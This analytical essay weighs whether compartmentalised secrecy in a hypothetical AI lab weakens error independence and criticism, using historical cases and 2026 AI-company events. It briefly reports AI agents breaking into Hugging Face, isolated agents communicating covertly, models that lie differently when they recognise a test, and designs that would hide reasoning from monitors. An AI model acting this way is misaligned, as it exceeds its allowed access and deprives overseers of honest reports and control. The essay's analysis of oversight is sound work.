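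The order matters here because it excluded researchers by nationality, regardless of what they were working on or whether anyone doubted their loyalty. It wasn't a hiring rule, it lasted less than three weeks, and it left Anthropic's foreign staff with access to the company's other models. Nobody has shown that it caused research errors. Homeland Security Newswire, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

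If Larch adopted such a rule, both of its lie-detection teams would lose the same kinds of people on the same day. This might reduce the teams' independence less than it seems, because nationality is only a rough guide to how somebody thinks. A French and an American researcher who trained in the same laboratory may well share more blind spots than two Americans from different fields. The greater danger is that the remaining candidates come from the same few university departments and companies.

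A government can vet people individually instead of imposing a ban. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the order to Anthropic offered AI companies help with vetting their staff, and Homeland Security Newswire argues for published, risk-based rules that would let foreign employees keep contributing. Careful vetting would preserve more variety than a ban, though it would presumably still favour people with conventional careers and few foreign contacts.

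### Insulated groups

Secrecy also keeps out people who might object. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), which drew on American foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, the psychologist Irving Janis argued that close-knit groups are prone to what he called groupthink, in which they stop looking for reasons they might be wrong. He thought the danger was greatest when a group was cut off from outside experts and had a leader who made his own preference clear.

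The evidence only partly supports the theory. Experiments have found harm more consistently from leaders who push their own view than from closeness among members, and few have tested insulation on its own. Janis also started from decisions he already knew had turned out badly, which makes the symptoms easy to find.

If Janis was right, groupthink makes each team more likely to be wrong, which raises p, but it doesn't necessarily make two teams' mistakes more alike. Two insulated teams could talk themselves into different errors, which would leave ρ low. If both report to the same leader and know what he wants to hear, however, both are likely to err in his favour, and when he compares their reports he will find that they agree with each other and with him.

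The evidence about what happens inside a compartment is firmer. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people answered factual questions, then revised their answers after hearing other people's. The group's answers were fairly accurate at first, but after the revisions they were closer together and further from the truth, and people were more confident in them. Ten researchers who share everything within a compartment are in much the same position, so Larch shouldn't count their views as ten independent opinions.

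### Whether isolated laboratories grow apart

A defender of compartments can reply that teams become less alike over time. Two groups may begin with the same training and briefing, but each will have its own early successes, hire people who like its methods and develop its own idea of what a good result looks like. After some years they might make quite different mistakes. Each would also cite its own secret reports, which the other couldn't read, so they would have less reading in common.

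Wu and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that denser collaboration among universities was associated with a narrower range of topics in physics, and they interpret this mainly as an effect of the collaboration. They also describe a field experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani, in which 733 programmers competed to write software for comparing genetic sequences. Programmers who could see each other's intermediate results converged on the most successful approach, while those who couldn't tried a much more diverse range. The open group still did better. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the problem being relatively simple, and suggest that a harder one might reverse the result.

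Separation therefore seems to preserve differences, and may let them grow, but it's less clear that it creates them. The stealth teams at Lockheed and Northrop began with different kinds of engineers in charge, and the government founded Livermore to do things differently from Los Alamos. So both cases are weak evidence about two compartments that one security office staffed from the same list of cleared applicants.

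Different approaches don't guarantee different mistakes, either. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that programs that looked moderately different still tended to fail on the same inputs. Examining the faults by hand, they found that even programs that failed on different inputs often had the same underlying fault. A visitor to two of Larch's compartments might see different equipment, jargon and theories of why models lie, and not notice that both teams had assumed the model couldn't tell when somebody was testing it.

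Distinct laboratory cultures take years to develop, and an AI project might have to make its most important decisions within a few years of opening. Staff could also move between compartments, as Mara might, and bring their habits with them.

### Teams made of AI agents

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with some independence, can already do part of the work of an AI laboratory. Larch is building a single model, and each of its compartments would probably use that model for its own research. Copies of a model have the same weights and differ only in their instructions, the material they have processed and the randomness in how they generate text. Because of this randomness, copies don't always make the same slips, but they all share any misconception the model acquired in training.

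Nogueira and colleagues measured how much this matters for code by having twelve language models write programs for 224 problems and combining the results by majority vote. Votes among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, that share fell to 24 per cent. Changing the instructions, for example by asking for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. So Larch would get very little independence by giving copies of its model different instructions in different compartments.

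Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong picked the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for random guessing.

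Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More surprisingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this, since two good models that agree on the right answer will both be marked wrong if the key is wrong. But if the finding holds, a project that picks the best available models for its teams will also pick the ones whose mistakes overlap most.

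Kim and colleagues also found that a model grading weaker models gave them higher marks than they deserved, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. If Larch used its own model to check a compartment's reports, the model would tend to approve the mistakes it had helped the compartment make.

Voting can achieve little when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Some of the shortfall presumably came from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones.

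Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, while about 115 times would be expected if they failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Even among faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 of 158 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

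Voting still reduced failures. Trios of programs that followed the majority failed 131 times in a million on average, compared with 387 for a single program, and Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and a vote easily removes errors that only one member makes. The worst trios still failed 419 times in a million, probably because at least two of their three members had made the same mistake.

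These studies all used programming tasks or test questions, and many of the models were well behind the best of late 2026. The models also worked separately, so the results don't show how much more similar their errors would have become if they had communicated. Few studies directly compare isolated and communicating agents on real research. *The Cost of Consensus* comes closest, with a simulation in which agents that frequently exchanged beliefs tended to settle on a wrong hypothesis, but those agents were much simpler than language models. Keeping agents apart might also be difficult, since METR reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated.

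## Duplicated effort and errors that no other team can catch

Suppose Larch has managed to fill its compartments with people who make different mistakes. That does the project little good unless the lessons of one compartment's failures reach people who can use them. This is the first half of the comparison premise. (Whether the people in charge act on what they hear is a separate problem.)

Strict need-to-know can cause two kinds of harm. A team may spend months on a dead end that another compartment has already explored, which wastes time and money. A team may also work near a danger it doesn't know about, even though people in another compartment fully understand it, and this can be much worse. Duplicated work is usually defended as a way of checking results, which can justify the wasted months but not the team's exposure to the danger.

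### Six teams and ten approaches

Say six of Larch's teams are looking for a way to stop the model lying, and there are ten approaches worth trying. A coordinator who hands out assignments can cover six of them. If the teams choose in isolation, some will choose the same one. When each team picks at random, the chance that all six miss a given approach is 0.9^6, or 53 per cent, so the number they cover is on average

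10 × (1 − 0.9^6) ≈ 4.7.

Random choice is a generous assumption, because people who have read the same papers tend to have the same favourite. Suppose each team has a 70 per cent chance of picking the favourite and otherwise chooses evenly among the other nine, which gives each of those a one-in-thirty chance per team. The average then falls to

(1 − 0.3^6) + 9 × (1 − (29/30)^6) ≈ 2.7.

| How the six teams choose | Approaches covered, on average | Chance that anyone tries a given unfashionable approach |
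|---|---|---|
| A coordinator assigns the favourite and five others | 6 | 56% |
| Each team picks at random | 4.7 | 47% |
| Each team has a 70% chance of picking the favourite | 2.7 | 18% |

In the last case, an average of about four of the six teams work on the favourite, and all six do 12 per cent of the time.

An open project might cover even fewer approaches, if everyone rushes to join whichever team has the first good result, but anybody in it can see that this is happening. A compartmented team sees only its own choice, and may well assume that the other five are working on the alternatives. Some researchers would happily take on an unfashionable approach if they knew that four other teams were already working on the favourite, but researchers at Larch have no way to find that out.

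To fix this, the coordinator needs only a list of six titles, without methods or results. In a secret project, though, even a title can be secret.

Teams also waste effort when they switch approaches. Suppose three of the nine other approaches have already failed in other compartments. A team that abandons the favourite and picks one of the nine at random has a one-in-three chance of choosing one that another team already knows is hopeless. A shared list of failures would prevent this, but it would save a rival just as much time if it leaked, so the security office has a decent reason to restrict access to it. Failures often go unreported in open science too, since journals prefer positive results, but academics can at least discuss them at conferences.

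### The Navy's A-12 and the knowledge it may have lacked

The United States may have spent heavily on this kind of repetition, though nobody has proved it. The A-12 Avenger was to be a stealth bomber for the Navy's aircraft carriers. According to official reviews summarized by the Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, the A-12 was a special access programme from the start, with tight controls on all its documents. Two groups of companies competed for it from 1984, and McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the development contract in January 1988. The Air Force had its own stealth aircraft, the F-117A and the B-2, which grew out of the stealth competition of the 1970s and had their own security compartments.

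*A-12 Avenger II*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, says that the composite materials in the structure saved less weight than expected, that heavier metal replaced some of them, and that the aircraft ended up 30 per cent over its design weight. By December 1990 the companies were almost two years behind schedule and spending at least $120 million a month. The Navy terminated the $4.8 billion contract in January 1991 and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion.

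The companies sued. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), they argued that their default was excused because the government had failed to share its "superior knowledge" of how to design and manufacture stealth aircraft. The argument had some legal basis, since an appeals court had already recognized that the government must not silently withhold information that a contractor vitally needs and can't easily discover.

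Testing the claim required finding out what the government knew. Officials gave ten members of the companies' legal team access to the B-2 and F-117A programmes, four of them to the most sensitive parts. In March 1993 a former Navy official testified under oath and revealed military secrets that neither side's lawyers had permission to know. Copies of his testimony circulated for a month before security officers noticed. A similar disclosure followed in July. The Air Force warned that even innocuous questions were now too risky, and the trial court stopped the inquiry. It thought that each side had enough evidence to make a persuasive case, but that any ruling "would be a sham" with so many facts hidden.

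The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that no court could decide the matter, so the companies kept the $1.35 billion but didn't get the $1.2 billion that a lower court had once awarded them. The justices pointed out that the government had kept claiming secrecy after opening both programmes to the lawyers, which suggested that it had other stealth programmes nobody had mentioned. The courts therefore could not tell how many compartments held relevant knowledge. The justices also left open whether the government has any duty to share highly classified information with a contractor.

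Twenty years after the cancellation, nobody outside the compartments could say whether knowledge from one secret aircraft would have saved another. There is reason to doubt the companies' claim that it would have, since they had more than a billion dollars at stake. Also, Northrop, which built the B-2, had been in the losing group, so some of what the winners wanted may have been a competitor's property as well as a military secret, and lifting the security rules would not have given it to them.

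The Navy's 1990 inquiry also found a more ordinary failure. According to FAS, the companies' cost reports showed clear signs of trouble, and a review of them concluded that the contract would probably exceed its ceiling by $1 billion. Managers on both sides preferred their own optimistic recovery plans and disregarded the financial analysts who raised the problem. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that production reports sent to the Navy should also have revealed the delays and shortages, but nobody was paying attention. In May 1990 the Navy took up a $1.2 billion option for six aircraft, although senior officials knew of recent warnings about cost, schedule and technical risk that had not reached top management. The Secretary of the Navy blamed errors of judgment in the programme's chain of supervision.

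None of this refutes the companies, since a project can both lack a neighbour's knowledge and ignore its own accountants. But people inside the A-12 programme already had the warnings about money and were cleared to read them, so better communication with the B-2 programme would not have made anyone heed them. The case is reasonable evidence that compartments can make it impossible to tell whether duplicated effort was avoidable, but weak evidence that they caused the A-12's failure.

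### Uranium in water at Oak Ridge

The second harm, a danger that only one compartment understands, can arise even when teams work on different problems. In the Manhattan Project, the bomb designers at Los Alamos understood a danger that the people enriching uranium at Oak Ridge badly needed to know about.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who was at Los Alamos, told the story in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. The Army wanted to keep Los Alamos's knowledge at Los Alamos, and most people at Oak Ridge didn't know what the uranium was for. But the Oak Ridge plant kept mismeasuring the enriched material, and another Los Alamos physicist, Emilio Segrè, insisted on going there to see why. He saw workers wheeling along a large bottle of uranium dissolved in water and asked whether they would handle enriched uranium the same way, and they said that of course they would.

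The Army already knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb required, and reasoned that the plant was safe because it would never have that much in one place. It didn't know that water slows neutrons down, and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium atoms. In water, a small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb can go critical, meaning that it starts a self-sustaining chain reaction. The radiation could kill everyone nearby, even though the uranium wouldn't explode like a bomb.

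Los Alamos calculated the safe quantities and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge. He found the problem worse than the first survey had suggested, partly because someone had counted the boxes of uranium in one room and missed a large stack on the other side of the wall. The officer in charge was reluctant to let him explain the physics. On Oppenheimer's instructions, Feynman told him that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there fully understood how it worked. The officer agreed, and engineers then redesigned the plant.

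Feynman was a famous raconteur recalling events from thirty years earlier, and he probably embellished the dialogue. But if he had the outline right, the discovery depended on luck. Segrè had gone to Oak Ridge to sort out some measurements, not to look for hazards. The staff there could not have asked Los Alamos how water affects neutrons, because they didn't know there was anything to ask. Need-to-know works reasonably well when people know what information they need, but it works badly for hazards because the people who need a warning often don't realize that they do.

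### What Soviet operators knew about their reactors

The warning at Oak Ridge arrived in time, but at Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, one warning never reached the operators and another reached them in a form they couldn't use. The main account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their 1986 report. The earlier report had relied on Soviet testimony that put nearly all the blame on the operators. The revision includes the findings of a later Soviet commission, which had compared the reactor's design with the safety rules in force when it was built.

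Reactors of the Chernobyl type had two faults that made each other worse. Cooling water absorbs some neutrons, so when it boiled into steam, the reaction could speed up, which made more steam. The control rods meant to stop the reaction had a section of graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. When an operator raised a rod all the way, 1.25 metres of water remained below the graphite. As the rod came back down, the graphite displaced that water, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons, the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. A full emergency shutdown took 18 seconds, and under some conditions it first raised the power.

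In November 1975 a reactor of this type in Leningrad had an accident that released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. According to the Soviet commission, the experts who met afterwards understood that the design was at fault, but nobody told the people who ran the other reactors. The IAEA report concludes that the staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature or causes of the Leningrad accident.

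Engineers discovered the rod defect in late 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and on the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. The chief designer did tell the other plants. He also announced a limit on how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but the operating rules never included one. Apparently many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

Nobody explained this to the operators, either. They had a rule about keeping the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but they thought its purpose was to keep the power evenly spread and didn't know that the number of rods also determined whether an emergency shutdown would work. On the night of the accident they had withdrawn so many rods that, by a later calculation, the equivalent of only eight remained. Then an operator pressed the shutdown button. The advisers think the descending rods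 were probably a decisive factor in the accident, although they also criticize the operators for breaking rules and for changing a test on the spot.

The two warnings failed for different reasons. Knowledge of what caused the Leningrad accident stayed with the people who had worked it out, much as it would have in a compartment. The warning about the rod defect reached every organization that needed it but changed nothing, because it came as a notice about a future restriction, without the reason that would have made an operator take it seriously. Feynman's demand to explain the physics would have applied here too. At Larch, a bulletin telling every compartment to avoid a certain test setting would be easy to approve but also to forget, while explaining how the model cheats at that setting might reveal a secret method.

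Explaining a flaw to operators has limits too, because it is a poor substitute for fixing the flaw. In a reply to the advisers published in Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, a former deputy chief engineer at Chernobyl, remarked bitterly that informed operators would at least know why they had died. He would rather have had a reactor that met its design standards. He was right to prefer a repair, though he had an obvious interest in blaming the designers.

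It is less clear how much the accident proves about compartments. The IAEA report lists inadequate exchange of safety information, weak regulation and a general lack of safety culture among the problems behind the accident, but it doesn't list secrecy rules. Bureaucratic habit and professional pride can keep operators ignorant even without such rules. A compartment makes the silence mandatory, so an engineer who wants to warn another plant has to break a rule to do it.

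### When repetition counts as replication

A defender of compartments could accept all this and still argue that duplicated work isn't wasted. When two teams unknowingly test the same approach, the second replicates the first, and science has too little replication.

Larch's ten approaches show how valuable that can be. Suppose only one of the ten works, and a team that tests an approach reaches the wrong verdict one time in five. If the coordinator spreads six teams over six approaches, the project gets the widest coverage, but no team's result is checked. The teams will report about 1.6 successes on average, of which only about 0.5 are real, so a reported success is right only 31 per cent of the time. If a second team with independent errors tests the same approach and also reports success, the chance that the approach works rises to 64 per cent.

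If the four teams that all chose the favourite make independent errors, their verdicts will conflict 59 per cent of the time, and anyone who compared the four reports would then know that at least one was wrong. If nobody compares them, each team acts on its own verdict and is wrong one time in five, so the project has paid for four tests but its results are no more reliable than a single test would make them. The teams' errors may not be independent, since whatever led them to the same favourite could also lead them to the same mistakes.

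A defender of compartments can also reply that open sharing spreads errors as well as corrections. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It reports 2,301 simulations of scientists exploring an artificial world. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network that she fitted to the data, and she could occasionally replace parts of it with parts of another scientist's. The scientists could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data they had, but Louis and Dubova, who had built the world, could also check how well it described the rest of that world.

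The simulated scientists overrated their theories, and overrated them more the harder the world was to explain. The simulations varied how strongly the scientists preferred to copy whichever theories looked best. Stronger copying made the theories look better on average, but their real average quality fell very slightly, as the worst theories improved and the best ones got worse. Theories about the same part of the world differed in their predictions only about a quarter as much in the communities that copied success most strongly as in those that copied it least. Some of the theories that everyone admired only fit noise in the data.

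This supports keeping teams from adopting each other's favourite theories too quickly, which is a fair argument for compartments. It gives less support to stopping teams from communicating. Scientists in the simulations who never learned from anyone else also overrated their theories, so isolation doesn't cure a team's overconfidence in its own work. The damage came from copying theories that looked successful, which is different from telling a colleague that a method failed or that a bottle of solution could kill her. Louis and Dubova did not model replication or secrecy, and every scientist in a given run followed the same copying rule, so the results don't show what would happen if one team copied while another checked.

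They do distinguish problems where the outcome depends on the best solution anyone finds from problems where it depends mainly on avoiding the worst. Copying apparent success hurts in the first kind but may suit the second. The search for a way to stop Larch's model lying is mostly a problem of the first kind, since one excellent method could make up for nine failures. Preventing an accident is closer to the second, since one uninformed team can cause an accident however much the others know. So the argument that sharing spreads errors has some force for research ideas but very little for hazards.

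False reports of failure complicate this. When Ash shared its run of bad luck, the other teams dropped a method that worked, and a list of dead ends could likewise lead teams to drop a good approach because of one faulty test. False alarms about hazards usually do less harm. If Los Alamos had been wrong about uranium in water, Oak Ridge would have spaced its boxes farther apart than necessary. A project could therefore reasonably share a warning about a hazard immediately, but hold back a report that a method doesn't work until a second team has tried it. Strict need-to-know rules block both kinds of report.

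Replication may achieve nothing even when somebody compares the results. Forgotten Chernobyl, a personal website, hosts a translated letter reporting the rod defect at Ignalina and noting that slightly smaller effects had already appeared at two Chernobyl reactors. If the translation is accurate, the writer had three sets of measurements from two plants, and they agreed. The rods stayed unchanged until after the explosion.

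## Whether criticism reaches the people who decide

A criticism can change a decision only if the critic knows enough to form it, has permission to state it, and can get it to someone cleared to hear it. That person then has to weigh it against evidence they can see for themselves. The letter from Ignalina reporting the rod defect seems to have failed only at this last step, and whoever sent it did about as much as a critic can do. In a compartmented project, a criticism can fail much earlier, and often nobody will know enough to think of it.

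### Half a criticism in each compartment

Suppose Ash tells Larch's director that its lie detector catches 95 per cent of lies on a well-known set of questions. Mara, who filters the training text, knows that a copy of those questions slipped into it. The model may therefore recognise the test and lie differently on it than it does elsewhere, in which case Ash's figure means very little. But Mara doesn't know which questions Ash uses, and Ash doesn't know what is in the training text, so neither can see the problem or has a reason to look for it.

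Now suppose somebody mentions the name of Ash's test over lunch. Mara can now form the criticism, but to state it she has to reveal her compartment's secret, the contents of the training text, and admit that she heard one of Ash's secrets. Her manager isn't cleared for Ash's work. Only the director is cleared for both, so the manager sends her a carefully worded note saying that a problem in the data might affect Ash's results. The director has only that sentence to weigh against Ash's charts. She asks Ash whether anything is wrong with the data, and Ash honestly answers that it knows of nothing.

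Everyone here except the person at lunch followed a sensible rule. At a meeting like the Los Alamos colloquium, Mara would have heard Ash name its test and could have spoken up.

If only the director may compare the compartments' work, one person has to catch any flaw that a compartment misses in its own work. Suppose Larch were open and fifty colleagues read Ash's report, each with a 3 per cent chance of noticing the flaw. The chance that at least one of them would notice is 1 − 0.97^50, or 78 per cent. A director who is ten times as likely as any one of them to notice it has a 30 per cent chance. The 78 per cent is too high, because people with similar training miss similar things. Still, the director would do better only if the fifty were equivalent to fewer than twelve independent readers.

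She is also judging her own decisions. She probably chose Ash's approach, defended its budget and told the government that it was going well. Groves, who saw nearly the whole of the Manhattan Project, was in much the same position.

### Structural secrecy

Criticism can fail to reach decision-makers even in organizations that have no secrets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, identified one cause, which she called "structural secrecy". Ordinary specialist departments and layers of management can keep safety information from the people who need it, without anyone trying to hide it. Specialists can't easily follow each other's work, and each summary written for a superior tends to leave out some of the doubts.

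On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, argued in a teleconference that cold weather could make the rockets' seals fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that NASA had come to treat eroded seals as normal because earlier flights had returned safely with them. Engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when the managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

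The NASA managers on that call heard the criticism but weighed it badly. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials with the final say over the launch didn't know the call had taken place. Of these two failures, only the second was structural secrecy.

Barkett and colleagues argue that safety teams, product teams and leaders at AI laboratories have different incentives and see different information, so a safety researcher's concern may never affect the decision to release a model. The people who attack a model to find its weaknesses may document what they find without authority to change the outcome. The paper treats the public resignations of safety researchers at several companies as evidence of this pattern.

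That evidence is rather thin. A researcher who resigns because her company puts products first may have had a full hearing and lost the argument. The paper's three historical cases, including Challenger, were chosen because investigators had documented those failures thoroughly, and the paper says they can't show how often such organizations fail. It makes a good case that structural secrecy could occur in AI companies, but a weaker case that such secrecy explains particular decisions there.

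Where structural secrecy does occur, compartments make it worse, because they forbid the usual remedy of walking down the corridor and telling somebody else.

### Szilard's complaint

In February 1944 Leo Szilard, a physicist who worked on reactors for the Manhattan Project, wrote out what he wanted to tell Vannevar Bush about how the project had treated its scientists. His main complaint in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944) was that the scientists couldn't discuss the important questions adequately with one another. This made it hard for them to form sound opinions, and when they did, they couldn't put a joint recommendation on record. He thought the competent scientists often recognised a bad decision at once, while the officials took four to eight months to admit it.

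His best example concerns whether a bomb was possible. From the autumn of 1940, the rules prohibited groups doing related uranium work from freely exchanging views. At Columbia, Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying fission while Harold Urey worked on separating uranium-235. Szilard says he and Fermi had made the relevant nuclear measurements, but had too little contact with Urey to realise that separated uranium would make a small bomb possible. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects together, did realise it. This is almost exactly Mara's situation, because each group had half of the idea.

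Later rules let the scientists see more, but still not enough. The chemical company du Pont, which was building the plutonium reactors, sent its blueprints to Chicago, but the scientists there said they couldn't tell from the drawings alone whether the reactors would work. Szilard also describes what the laboratory called the "question-answer" game, in which du Pont got expert answers to its questions but never the scientists' opinion of the plan. If du Pont asked for a safe distance between two reactors, for example, the scientists made the most pessimistic assumptions they could think of and arrived at ten miles. They would have given a very different answer if someone had asked them to balance safety against labour, materials and time.

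The clearest case of a lost criticism dates from the beginning of 1942 or shortly before. Arthur Compton had just taken charge of the Chicago work, but the authority to obtain its materials went to Eger Murphree. At a meeting Compton chaired, the scientists agreed unanimously that this arrangement might wreck the project. Nobody recorded their opinion or sent it to Bush. Compton later wrote to ask for the authority but didn't make clear that everyone competent to judge agreed with him. Bush found out gradually, from private conversations with Szilard and two others.

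Secrecy rules didn't cause that failure, since everyone at the meeting was free to hear the criticism and Bush was cleared for everything. Szilard blamed what he called the exclusion principle, under which the people with authority had no direct knowledge of the work and relied on what others told them. "If one knows only what one is told," he wrote, "one does not know enough". Compartments make this reliance on secondhand information worse, but a project could easily have the same problem without them.

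He was equally critical of the committee that supervised the programme. Its three project leaders were the only members who worked on uranium full time, and each knew little about the others' projects. They were also rivals, so it was awkward for any of them to promote his own project or judge a competing one. Many scientists believed that the views of James Conant, Bush's deputy, always prevailed. If so, the committee could in theory compare every separation method, but in practice the comparison depended largely on one man who worked on uranium part time.

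Szilard was not a neutral witness, since he had proposed a reactor cooled by liquid metal and the project hadn't supported it. He was also too pessimistic. He gave both the gaseous diffusion plant and du Pont's reactors about an even chance of success, and they all worked. Du Pont had built its reactors with more channels for uranium than the Chicago physicists thought necessary, and the first reactor needed them when an unexpected fission product began to suppress the reaction. The memorandum is good evidence that the scientists' criticism often didn't reach Bush, or reached him late, but it doesn't show that Bush would have been right to accept all of it.

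### The rescue mission in Iran

In April 1980 the United States tried to rescue the hostages whom Iranian militants had held in Tehran since November. Eight helicopters set off for a meeting point in the desert, and the plan needed at least six. Two dropped out on the way and a third broke down on arrival, so the commanders called off the mission. As the force was leaving, a helicopter hit a transport plane and eight servicemen died.

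The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway to review the mission. Their *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), usually called the Holloway report, accepted that the mission needed strict secrecy because it depended on surprise. But it found that nobody independent had examined the plan. To keep the secret, the planners had in effect reviewed their own work as they went along, and the Joint Chiefs had largely done without the staff officers who would normally have criticized the plan.

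Secrecy also stopped some people from asking useful questions. On the way to the meeting point, the helicopters ran into large clouds of suspended dust, which surprised the pilots. The mission's weather forecasters knew that such clouds occurred in the region and had written about them. For security reasons, though, they didn't brief the pilots directly, and an intelligence officer passed on the forecasts. A pilot talking to a forecaster might have asked what else could go wrong, but these pilots, like the staff at Oak Ridge, didn't know there was anything to ask about.

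One pilot turned back in the dust with failing instruments. He later said he would have continued if he had known the weather was clear at the meeting point, but the force was keeping radio silence. His helicopter would have been the sixth the commanders needed.

The Holloway group thought the mission's basic idea was sound, and didn't claim that any one change would have guaranteed success. The failure also had mechanical causes, and reviewers who know how a plan ended can easily find its weaknesses. But the group thought that such plans needed an independent check, and recommended a standing panel of cleared officers to provide one. This is fairly strong evidence that the comparison premise is weak in practice, because it comes from military men who took secrecy seriously and still concluded that secrecy had deprived the planners of critics.

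### Three dismissals at OpenAI

AI companies had their own dispute over criticism and secrecy in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to The Wall Street Journal, they had raised concerns inside the company about possible new model designs that could speed up progress but make models harder to understand or control. Current models write out much of their reasoning, which lets people monitor it, but the new designs might let models reason more without writing it down.

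OpenAI told the newspaper that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a public statement in which OpenAI's research leaders added that the breach went beyond what the three had described. The leaders also said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would keep forgiving good-faith mistakes.

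The researchers dispute this. They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled and never shared confidential information outside the company. Balesni had written a proposal for companies to agree not to hide models' reasoning. He says he removed company secrets from it before sending it to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt of leaking to the press, which he denies. Balesni and Korbak say company leaders cited their use of disappearing messages on the Signal app. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal for this, but that the app wasn't the only reason.

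Korbak had worked with METR, an outside reviewer, on its investigation of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he said he was fired for how he communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and had then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

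Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right, because the evidence is the information OpenAI says the three mishandled. But the criticism did reach people who could act on it. Balesni had posted a link to a similar proposal by Greenblatt in a channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, and he says he discussed his own proposal with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree about keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. Staff could also complain openly until shortly before the dismissals. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes a September post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

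The dismissals are therefore a poor example of criticism failing to reach leaders, but they may make future criticism less likely to reach them. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or to raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI treated him fairly, because employees who can't tell which conversations will get them into trouble are likely to avoid some that the rules permit. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules about how staff may deal with auditors, which would help in either case.

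### What outside evaluators may see and publish

An outside evaluator has no career to protect inside the company, but the company decides what the evaluator may see. Two people familiar with talks on the terms of outside evaluation told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that on 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings without such control, and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

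Both companies objected to parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions. Anthropic did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't asking to approve whole reports, that it redacted only confidential material, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

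A week later Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. The agreement excludes model architectures, customer data and legally privileged information. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval before it publishes.

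In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. The exclusion of architectures leaves part of that gap open, and the designs that worried the three OpenAI researchers were architectures. An evaluator working under METR's terms might notice that a new model wrote down less of its reasoning, but couldn't examine the design to find out why.

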